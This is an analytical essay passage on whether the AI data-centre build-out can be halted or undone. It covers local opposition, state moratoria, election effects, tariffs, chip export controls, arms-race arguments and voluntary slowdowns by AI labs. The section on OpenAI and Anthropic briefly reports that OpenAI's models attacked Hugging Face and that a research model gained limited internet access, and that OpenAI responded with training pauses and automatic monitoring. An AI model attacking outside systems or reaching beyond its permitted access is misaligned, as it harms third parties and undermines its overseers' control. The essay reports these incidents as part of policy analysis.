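A hardware loop that takes a decade or more to accelerate gives people plenty of time to object. Data centres can raise electricity bills, make noise and use a lot of water. Residents complain to councils and governors, who refuse permits or attach conditions, and developers then build less or build later. This political response is a balancing loop, and it is directly relevant to premise 5, that nothing physical, financial or political can halt the build-out.

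### How data centres create opposition

Energy costs are opponents' main complaint, according to Korolov. In North Carolina, a developer dropped a planned 250 MW data centre after protests about water use, air quality and costs (Fortune, 2026). Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, said the bill for new infrastructure goes to "the people, the consumers of the utility."

In a survey that Korolov cites, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, up from 42% in the summer of 2025. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local resistance, found in its report *Q1 2026* that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled.

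Fortune (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, though this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all Americans do. Data centres can raise electricity bills even for customers who live far away. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a think-tank commentary, adds that some people worry about AI taking jobs and about the power of large technology companies.

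Developers can't remove those worries by changing a building's design. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, by the cooling equipment maker Iceotope, reports that some plans fail even when they include closed-loop cooling and noise limits.

### Blocked, delayed or built anyway

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. In all of 2025, it blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion.

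These totals include both cancelled and delayed projects. Fortune (2026) reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. The Economist valued the projects cancelled after local pushback over three years at $85 billion. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), another tracker, Sightline Climate, had recorded only nine cancellations by February but found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late.

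Some of the abandoned projects were very large. S&P Global reports that protests and lawsuits led the developer QTS to abandon a 2,100-acre data centre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia in July 2026, after years of planning.

Data centres can also go ahead after opponents win a vote. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, and construction began weeks later. Developers have started to challenge refusals in court and have had some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

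If opponents kept up the pace of early 2026, they would disrupt about $520 billion of projects a year. This figure is not directly comparable with the roughly $725 billion that the largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026, because a project's announced value covers all its phases, often over many years, while capital spending covers one year. Investment in US data centres continued to grow after the record disruption of the first quarter. It reached $49.3 billion in the second quarter, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Industrial Info, a market research firm.

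The full effect may not be visible yet, however. A data centre can take more than four years from buying land to opening, so a project that residents defeat in 2026 might not have opened until 2030.

### Why planned capacity overstates the loss

Announcing a data centre costs very little. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised to open the first 300 MW in 2026. Satellite images show no sign of construction.

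By April 2026, large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect more than 410 GW of demand, nearly five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Data centres accounted for over 87% of this, or about 357 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of the data-centre requests as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 46 GW of credible projects.

James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, agrees that the queues were overstated, "especially in ERCOT, driven by speculation from developers" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra sells power to data centres, so Burke has little reason to play down real demand.

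Construction forecasts show a similar gap. Industrial Info lists 2,441 US data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, an average of about 200 a quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, it found only 42 highly likely to go ahead as planned. These 42 were larger than average, with a total value of $74 billion.

Researchers disagree about how many projects are late. Hiar (2026) reports in *Data center construction delays grow* that Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the 140 US projects due in 2026 to be delayed by opposition, limited power and equipment shortages. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline mostly tracks big, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be late. SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% in six months for hyperscalers' own data centres, and by less than 5% for rented ones.

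SemiAnalysis's unchanged forecast may be wrong, but it is based on satellite images and filings for individual sites, which are better evidence of near-term supply than a count of announcements. The early-stage projects it leaves out matter more for later years, since some would eventually have become data centres.

### Local moratoria

In late July 2026, Brookings counted at least 100 US localities with moratoria (legal pauses) on approving or building data centres. By mid-October there were more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

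Data center moratoria have had little effect so far. SemiAnalysis checked the projects in the affected areas one by one and found about 21 GW of planned capacity, of which only 2.3 GW was likely to be late. It expects 38 GW to open in the United States in 2027, so even if the 2.3 GW were never built, the loss would equal about three weeks of construction at that rate.

Most moratoria miss for one of three reasons:

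- **The site:** councils often pause data centres where nobody had serious plans to build one. Four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centres and only early-stage proposals.
- **The permit:** a project may already have the approval that the council has stopped giving.
- **The timing:** a project may not need that approval until after the pause ends.

The count of moratoria is therefore a better measure of public opinion than of construction. The audit also left out the statewide pause in Texas, which affected far more capacity.

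### New York and other states

New York was the first state to impose a pause. Its lawmakers passed a one-year ban on permits in June 2026, and on 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 MW. Hochul said that data centres threatened to raise utility bills and use up natural resources. The state plans to study data centres' effect on energy demand and make them pay more for power or supply their own.

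Lawmakers have meanwhile put aside a bill that would have longer-lasting effects than the pause. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) reports that the bill would require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and that it could affect existing sites. Developers can wait out a one-year pause, but they would have to meet the renewable power rule for as long as their data centres ran.

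Other states have mostly failed to pass statewide pauses. By July, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centres, and six of these bills had failed. Maine's legislature passed one that would have barred permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support. The bill would have changed little, since developers had planned less than 5 MW of data-centre capacity in the whole state.

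Oregon went further in October, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). The state had already frozen data-centre development on its own land, and it then stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause on AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. It would cover sites with a peak demand above 20 MW that use high-performance servers or liquid cooling, as well as those that develop or run AI models at scale. The bill had little support in July, though Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has also called for a national moratorium. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances, but President Trump could still veto it.

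### Texas and the November elections

Texas matters more than any other state because SemiAnalysis expects it to supply close to 30% of the US data-centre capacity added in 2028. In August 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid approvals while the grid operator, ERCOT, checked which projects in its queue were real. On 21 September he extended the pause to state environmental permits. The extension also affected data centres with their own gas turbines, because the turbines need air permits.

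Abbott's pause did not fully stop permitting. Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after he announced it.

Data centres then became an issue in the midterm elections on 3 November. Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until Texas passes laws to protect residents. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won after calling for a pause on all new data centre construction. Ohio elected Amy Acton, who wants to allow data centres only if they use union labour, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy.

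Analysts quickly published estimates of how much capacity these results put at risk. The energy analytics firm Orennia gave the largest, 191 GW (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The project tracker Cleanview gave a lower figure (Thomas, 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*).

| Estimate | Capacity | What it measures |
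|---|---|---|
| Orennia | 191 GW | Planned capacity that faces new risk after the elections |
| Cleanview | 158.6 GW | Planned capacity in nine states whose current or incoming governor backs a pause |
| SemiAnalysis, before the elections | about 30 GW | Capacity due in 2028 in states where a candidate backed a pause |
| SemiAnalysis, local moratoria only | 2.3 GW | Capacity likely to be late |

The estimates differ mainly because they count different projects. Cleanview's figure is 41% of all planned US capacity, which implies a total of about 387 GW. Running all of that at full power would use more than three-quarters of average US electricity generation. At $30 billion per gigawatt, Orennia's 191 GW would cost $5.7 trillion, about eight times what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Developers would have built much of this capacity many years from now, or not at all.

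Capacity due in the near future is more secure, because much of it is already being built. Cleanview counts 56.7 GW under construction in the United States, most of it unaffected by the new governors' pledges. Barkin and colleagues estimate that builders have already started on three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the top 20 states. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect more than 50 GW to open worldwide that year. SemiAnalysis counts over 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites, which nearly equals the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25 GW for the total.

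The risk in Texas also eased within two weeks of the vote. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that state regulators had begun reviewing permits again by 17 November. The pause had lasted about eight weeks.

Hinojosa could start another pause when she takes office in January. Texas's regular legislative session ends on 31 May, so a pause until then would last about four months. If the pause continued until new laws took effect in late summer, it would last about seven. Republicans still control the state senate, so she would need their agreement to pass those laws.

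SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW of data-centre capacity in 2028, about 18 GW of it in Texas. If a seven-month pause delayed every Texas data centre due that year by seven months, and openings were spread evenly over the year, about 10.5 GW would move into 2029, a sixth of the national total. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because some projects will already have their permits. AI companies would notice the delay, but most of the capacity projected for 2028 would still open that year.

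### Making large users pay

Many politicians want data centres to cover their own costs but don't want to halt construction. Barkin and colleagues found that nine of 20 candidates for governor wanted a pause and the other 11 wanted only to impose conditions on construction, with no clear split between the parties.

The main tool is a large-load tariff, a set of charges for customers that need a lot of power. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines for a data centre that has reserved 400 MW, and plans to recover the money through charges on the electricity it uses. If the data centre uses only 100 MW, it pays $50 million and other customers must cover the remaining $150 million. A tariff can require the data centre to pay for at least 80% of the power it reserved, even if it uses less. It would then pay $160 million, leaving $40 million for other customers.

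These charges also discourage speculation, because a developer that reserves power at five sites could have to pay for all five. Texas's Senate Bill 6 similarly requires applicants to document their right to use the site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept terms for cutting their use when the grid is short of power. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative applications then slowed. The minimum fee is tiny compared with the $30 billion cost of a 1 GW data centre, so the proof of land rights probably does more to deter speculators.

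*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) notes that the way utilities make money complicates these efforts. Regulators usually let utilities earn a return on the equipment they build, so a utility can profit from an optimistic forecast of demand. Changes in state policy add uncertainty. *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026) reports that newly elected leaders in the region served by PJM's grid will help write rules on when data centres must reduce their electricity use.

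Some companies have already pledged to cover the costs they cause. Brookings wants binding rules instead, and a bill to protect electricity customers, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has advanced in the US House of Representatives. Barkin and colleagues think developers can accept most such conditions. Electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's cost, so these rules may reduce residents' hostility without making many projects unprofitable.

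### Where blocked projects go

Iceotope claims that money for data centres "relocates" when a community refuses one. This is plausible, since hyperscalers have kept their spending plans high, but national totals can't show whether a particular project moved. Iceotope sells equipment to data centres, so it has an interest in continued construction.

The surplus of early-stage projects makes moving easier. A hyperscaler that loses one site can often choose another where a developer has already bought land and applied for power. But it is unlikely to find an empty building to rent, because only about 1% of data-centre space was vacant in 2025, according to Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026). A project that moves may therefore still open later than planned.

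Axios expects that new rules could push data centres away from cities. Restrictions can also push them to other countries. In *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection*, Thakur (2026) names Dublin, Frankfurt and Singapore among the established hubs that have begun to resist new data centres. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter conditions, and many developers built in nearby Johor, Malaysia. There is less evidence that the recent US moratoria have sent projects abroad.

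Developers have moved towards on-site power. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI sites that generate their own electricity, including 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. This is far more than the 15 to 27 GW that the IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply by 2030, partly because these sites need spare generators. Long queues for grid connections explain much of the shift, so it isn't clear how much of it is due to opposition.

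Generating power on site also gives communities new reasons to reject data centers. In Memphis, residents feared that xAI's gas turbines would make already poor air worse, and the NAACP, a civil rights group, sued the company.

Ordinary permitting can delay a data centre even without a moratorium, as it has for one that Oracle and STACK Infrastructure plan in New Mexico. The developers wanted to power it with two separate gas plants. Each would officially emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and extended their review by three months.

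In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines in its plans with fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, began a full review after the pipeline company failed to get approval from the state's historic preservation office. Oracle had told investors to expect the first capacity in early 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect power in 2029.

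They consider such cases rare among well-funded projects already under way. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026), however, reports that local opposition and shortages of workers and equipment threaten even prominent projects backed by large technology companies.

### A pause or more oversight

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a non-profit, wants an 18-month pause on new large data centres in Tennessee, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Florida. In *4 Reasons the Southeast Should Pause the Data Center Gold Rush*, Smith argues that the region should set its rules before developers start building. Smith's reasons are pollution and secrecy, higher electricity bills, the danger of a financial crisis if AI doesn't pay off, and the possibility that companies will lose control of AI.

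The argument about bills is the most convincing. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, plans roughly $50 billion of new projects, mostly power plants, as data centres grow from 19% of its industrial demand. These plants will last for decades, so other customers may have to pay for them if the AI companies need less power than they forecast. Smith also warns that bills in parts of the region could rise by up to 57% by 2030. That figure probably comes from a university study. According to Korolov, the largest increases in that study are in Virginia and Texas, neither of which is among the five states.

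A regional pause would do much less to reduce the other large risks. If developers built the same data centres in Texas or Arizona, a financial crisis or a loss of control over AI would still affect the Southeast.

Brookings argues that moratoria may quiet local resistance for a while but won't slow projects already under way or reduce demand for compute. It recommends public reporting, audits, agreements that give communities a share of the benefits, and protection for electricity customers. If a state imposes a moratorium, Brookings wants officials to use the time to gather data and consult residents.

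Both sides want lasting rules, but they disagree on whether states can write them while construction continues. A pause gives developers a reason to accept new laws quickly, because they can't build until the laws pass. But it can also reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act, as may have happened in New York, where the renewable power bill is still pending during the moratorium.

Permanent rules could slow the feedback loop more than a pause. A one-year pause delays projects once, after which growth can resume at its old rate. A rule that adds six months to every project lengthens the time it takes to turn revenue into new compute, which slows growth for as long as the rule lasts. Large-load tariffs could instead speed growth if they remove enough speculative applications to shorten the queue for serious projects.

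In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and Brookings reports that his administration has put more effort into faster permits and new energy supplies than into gathering data on the effects. But states and local councils control most of the permits that opponents have used to block projects. Faster federal reviews might have helped Oracle with its pipeline, but they would not have given it the right to cross New Mexico's land.

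## Whether anyone could halt the build-out

Local moratoria and new rules have delayed some data centres, but the build-out has continued. People who accept premise 5 expect this. They think competition prevents any company or country from stopping, because each does better by building while its rivals build, and none can trust the others to stop.

### Unable or unwilling

Even if all of this is right, and nobody will halt the build-out, it doesn't follow that nobody can. The British government could ban cars next year, but it won't, because too many voters need them. The distinction matters because an accident or an election can quickly change what governments are willing to do.

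Building because rivals build isn't always profitable, either. A company that stops ordering chips just before a glut saves money and can buy compute cheaply afterwards. The competition argument also applies only to companies that compete with each other. ASML isn't racing against OpenAI, and a government that stopped every AI company in its territory at once would remove each company's fear that the others would overtake it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that some kinds of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

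Limits on hardware also require less trust than limits on software, because outsiders can detect a data centre much more easily than they can tell what its chips are calculating. Epoch AI already tracks data centres by satellite, and a government could do it better.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, questions whether AI development is an arms race at all. In her example, two sides each own ten units of wealth. Building powerful AI costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other side's ten. With those payoffs, building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a chance that building AI destroys everything both sides own. If that chance is 50%, each side does best by copying the other. Her numbers also give the best choice for other chances:

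| Chance of destruction | Best choice if the other side stops | Best choice if the other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Stop | Build |
| Above 90% | Stop | Stop |

In Grace's model, if the chance that AI destroys humanity is between 45% and 90%, both sides will stop if each expects the other to. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put that chance at 5% to 10%, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But she made up the payoffs, and the thresholds depend on them. If each side lost 100 units from destruction instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%.

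Grace's game fits the race to build the most capable AI better than it fits the hardware build-out. One more data centre is unlikely to destroy anything by itself, and it can earn money whatever rivals do. The data centre's owner therefore has less reason to stop than a player in the game.

### The case that AI is inevitable

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, make the strongest statement of inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

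Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies. When the Spanish reached Mexico, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency and tax officials.

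Barnett and his co-authors then list restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread over the internet. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail whenever it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

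Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies often leave useful inventions unused, as the Aztecs did when they put wheels on toys but not on carts. Drago also calls the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people held back lacked decisive advantages. This is a fair criticism of how the essay treats history, although its authors could answer it by naming the decisive technologies in advance. Drago's other complaint, that nobody needs to recruit staff for something inevitable, is weaker, because Barnett and his co-authors openly say they want automation to arrive sooner.

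Nuclear weapons are their main example of a technology that countries could not give up. But only nine countries have them, and others that could have built them, such as Germany and Japan, have not. Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's more impressive feats of coordination. It works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. AI chips are also a physical input that few companies can make.

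The Mechanize essay contains another reason to think control over chips would matter. Barnett and his co-authors infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If models appear soon after the necessary compute does, whoever controls the supply of compute has considerable control over when new models appear.

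Barnett and his co-authors also concede that delaying a technology may be possible. Even a ten-year halt to data centre construction would be consistent with their thesis, as long as somebody eventually resumed building. Grace thinks people often mistakenly treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

### Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and edited embryos

Grace argues that people regularly slow valuable technologies out of caution. For example, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. It is less clear whether anyone has given up a technology that offered gains as large as those AI companies expect.

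US electricity companies ordered large numbers of nuclear reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, then cancelled more than 100 of them, though no law required it. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and construction went far over budget. Safety rules then became stricter, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The companies lost little by cancelling, because they could burn coal and gas instead. Barnett and his co-authors make the same point about substitutes, and they are right about it.

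The US nuclear build-out also took a long time to stop. Companies finished many of the reactors they had started, so nuclear output kept rising long after new orders ended. France kept building until nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of its electricity, but this did not push the United States to catch up.

Supersonic airliners are a better test of the competition argument, because governments did see them as a race. President Kennedy backed an American airliner in 1963, when Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and the Soviet Union developed one too. Congress cut off funding in 1971 after objections to the cost and noise, although the rival projects were still going. Two years later, US regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that only Air France and British Airways bought it.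 The United States gave up only a few hours saved on long flights for people who could afford the fare. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on flights over land, so even a halt of half a century may not be permanent.

Germline editing changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos, and later generations inherit the changes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court in China later sent him to prison. Dozens of countries prohibit germline editing, which Grace finds striking because no worldwide agreement required them to, and because genetic changes could make a country more competitive. But parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by having embryos tested, and a country would wait at least 20 years for any economic benefit. Barnett and his co-authors say much the same about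 human cloning.

None of these technologies offered anything like the gains that AI companies expect, or those already made by Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue grew 12-fold in a year. They therefore don't show that governments would give up such a profitable technology. The supersonic case does show that a country can stop developing a technology while its rivals continue, if it decides the technology isn't worth much. Governments might decide the same about AI if its revenue disappointed them.

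### Where the supply chain could stop

The AI build-out should be easier to halt than most technologies because few companies make the key machines, chips and memory. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

A halt would have to work at only one stage, but the effects would depend on which.

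| Stage | Main companies | Effect of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Chip factories can't expand much, but existing ones keep working |
| Processors and packaging | TSMC | Most new AI chips stop arriving within months |
| Stacked memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | New processors have no memory to go with them |
| Data centres | The hyperscalers and their developers | New chips pile up without buildings or power |

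The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could each stop or badly slow the build-out by law. They are very unlikely to do so, because they would give up some of their countries' most profitable business and face enormous pressure from the United States.

Halting the supply of chips would also leave the existing ones running, and developers would keep improving the software. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years. Progress would probably be slower without new compute for experiments, but a ban on training powerful models would still become harder to enforce as smaller groups became able to train them.

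In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, argued similarly that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", partly because the cost of building it falls every year and more people can try. This is a good reason to doubt that a permanent ban on superintelligence would work, but it applies poorly to halting the hardware build-out, because a gigawatt data centre is very hard to hide.

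### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best available test of whether governments can control the supply of compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a low share for a country with roughly a sixth of the world's economy. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and about what the largest American site had in September 2024.

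The controls don't explain the whole gap. American companies own the largest cloud businesses and would probably have bought most of the chips anyway.

Smugglers also move chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI has estimated how many, using indictments and other evidence, and its figure is somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates. Customs records probably miss many of these chips, so China's true share may be above 10%. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allow.

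China's own chips are a more lasting way around the controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter US controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales. But the think tank IFP argues that Huawei can't make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict the equipment it would need. Both can be true, because the controls have kept the Chinese market small enough for Huawei to lead it without producing at scale.

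Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are likely to hold better than restrictions on chips. A smuggler can hide chips in ordinary cargo, but ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are about the size of a bus and need specialists to install and maintain them. Britain's ban on machinery exports failed because a foreign workshop could build a machine from smuggled designs, whereas drawings alone are far from enough to copy ASML's machines.

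Export controls show that governments can influence where chips go, but not that they can reduce the total, because buyers elsewhere took the chips that China couldn't have and worldwide sales of compute kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. The United States also adopted the controls to stay ahead of China, so they are little evidence that it would restrain itself. It has wavered even on these controls. Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 chip to China.

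The size of the American lead weakens one common argument against a pause. If the United States stopped adding compute while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need a little over two years to catch up from the current ratio of 72 to 10, and longer if IFP is right about Huawei. The United States could therefore halt its build-out for several months without losing its lead in hardware. It might lose some of its advantage in other ways, for instance if Chinese developers found better algorithms during the pause.

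### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also introduced automatic monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

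In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

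Anthropic called in June for an option to slow or pause AI development. By November Amodei was arguing for slower progress, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

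These decisions count against the claim that competition makes any voluntary slowdown impossible. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work in August while its main rival carried on. But the slowdowns were too short to affect the hardware build-out. At the current growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute increases by about 3% in 11 days and 12% in six weeks. Chips already on order keep arriving, and a company can use idle ones to serve customers.

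OpenAI's safety measures may even increase demand for chips, because the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes into future models, so if the company expected a long pause, training no new models for two years, it would need far fewer chips unless customers used the spare capacity. Its existing contracts would still oblige it to pay for many of the chips it no longer needed, so new orders would fall first.

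### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in ability. Pachocki had suggested measuring ability by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

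Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later with the company's loss figures and an offer to work together on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He writes that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

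Kaplan's last point matters for hardware because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute. A company that had reached its limit on loss could keep buying chips for reinforcement learning, or to run more copies of its existing models. The proposal would therefore restrain the build-out only if ever-larger pretraining runs were the main reason for it. Altman doesn't want development to stop, either, and in the same announcement he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

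Critics doubt that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Amodei has since outlined a law with speed limits that would at least bind his own company as well as its rivals.

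The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*), so his administration is unlikely to halt their construction, though it clearly has the power to make building them much harder.

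### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but not how much hardware each may build. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

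A hotline could help the United States and China manage an accident, and regular contact might build some of the trust that, according to the competition argument, is missing. OpenAI wants to go further and says it will advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

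The United States and China would find it hard to agree on terms. A freeze on new AI hardware at today's levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China, and China would have little reason to accept that. It would probably demand an end to export controls, which Amodei wants to keep while the two countries negotiate. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, which gives it some reason to compromise. Each side would also need to count the other's chips, which would probably require inspectors inside the data centres as well as satellites.

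## What irreversible would mean

Premise 6 is that nobody can undo what the loop has built. A freeze on new AI hardware, for example, would leave the existing data centres standing, and premise 6 concerns what would happen to them afterwards. People easily confuse it with premise 5 because they often call anything they expect to continue "irreversible".

A feedback loop can be easy to stop even if its effects are hard to undo. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ended within a few years, when investors stopped funding new lines, but trains still run on many of the routes. Bitcoin mining is closer to being hard to stop and easy to undo. When China banned it in 2021, many miners moved their machines abroad and carried on. If people lost interest in bitcoin, though, mining would leave little behind, because the chips can do almost nothing else.

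"Irreversible" can mean at least four things:

- **Sunk money:** owners can't turn the assets back into the money they spent.
- **Path dependence:** going back costs more each year, because later choices build on earlier ones.
- **Lasting knowledge:** people can't unlearn published methods or recall models that others have downloaded.
- **Dependent interests:** companies, workers and governments come to rely on the build-out and defend it.

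A change can be irreversible in one sense but not in others. The investors in a bankrupt data centre, for example, have lost their money for good, even if somebody clears the site a year later.

### Sunk money

Economists have the most exact definition. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calls an investment irreversible when the owner can't get the money back, usually because the asset is useful only to one company or industry. If demand for steel falls, a steelmaker gains little by selling its plant to another steelmaker, who faces the same fall in demand. Computers are a milder case because any industry can use them, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price.

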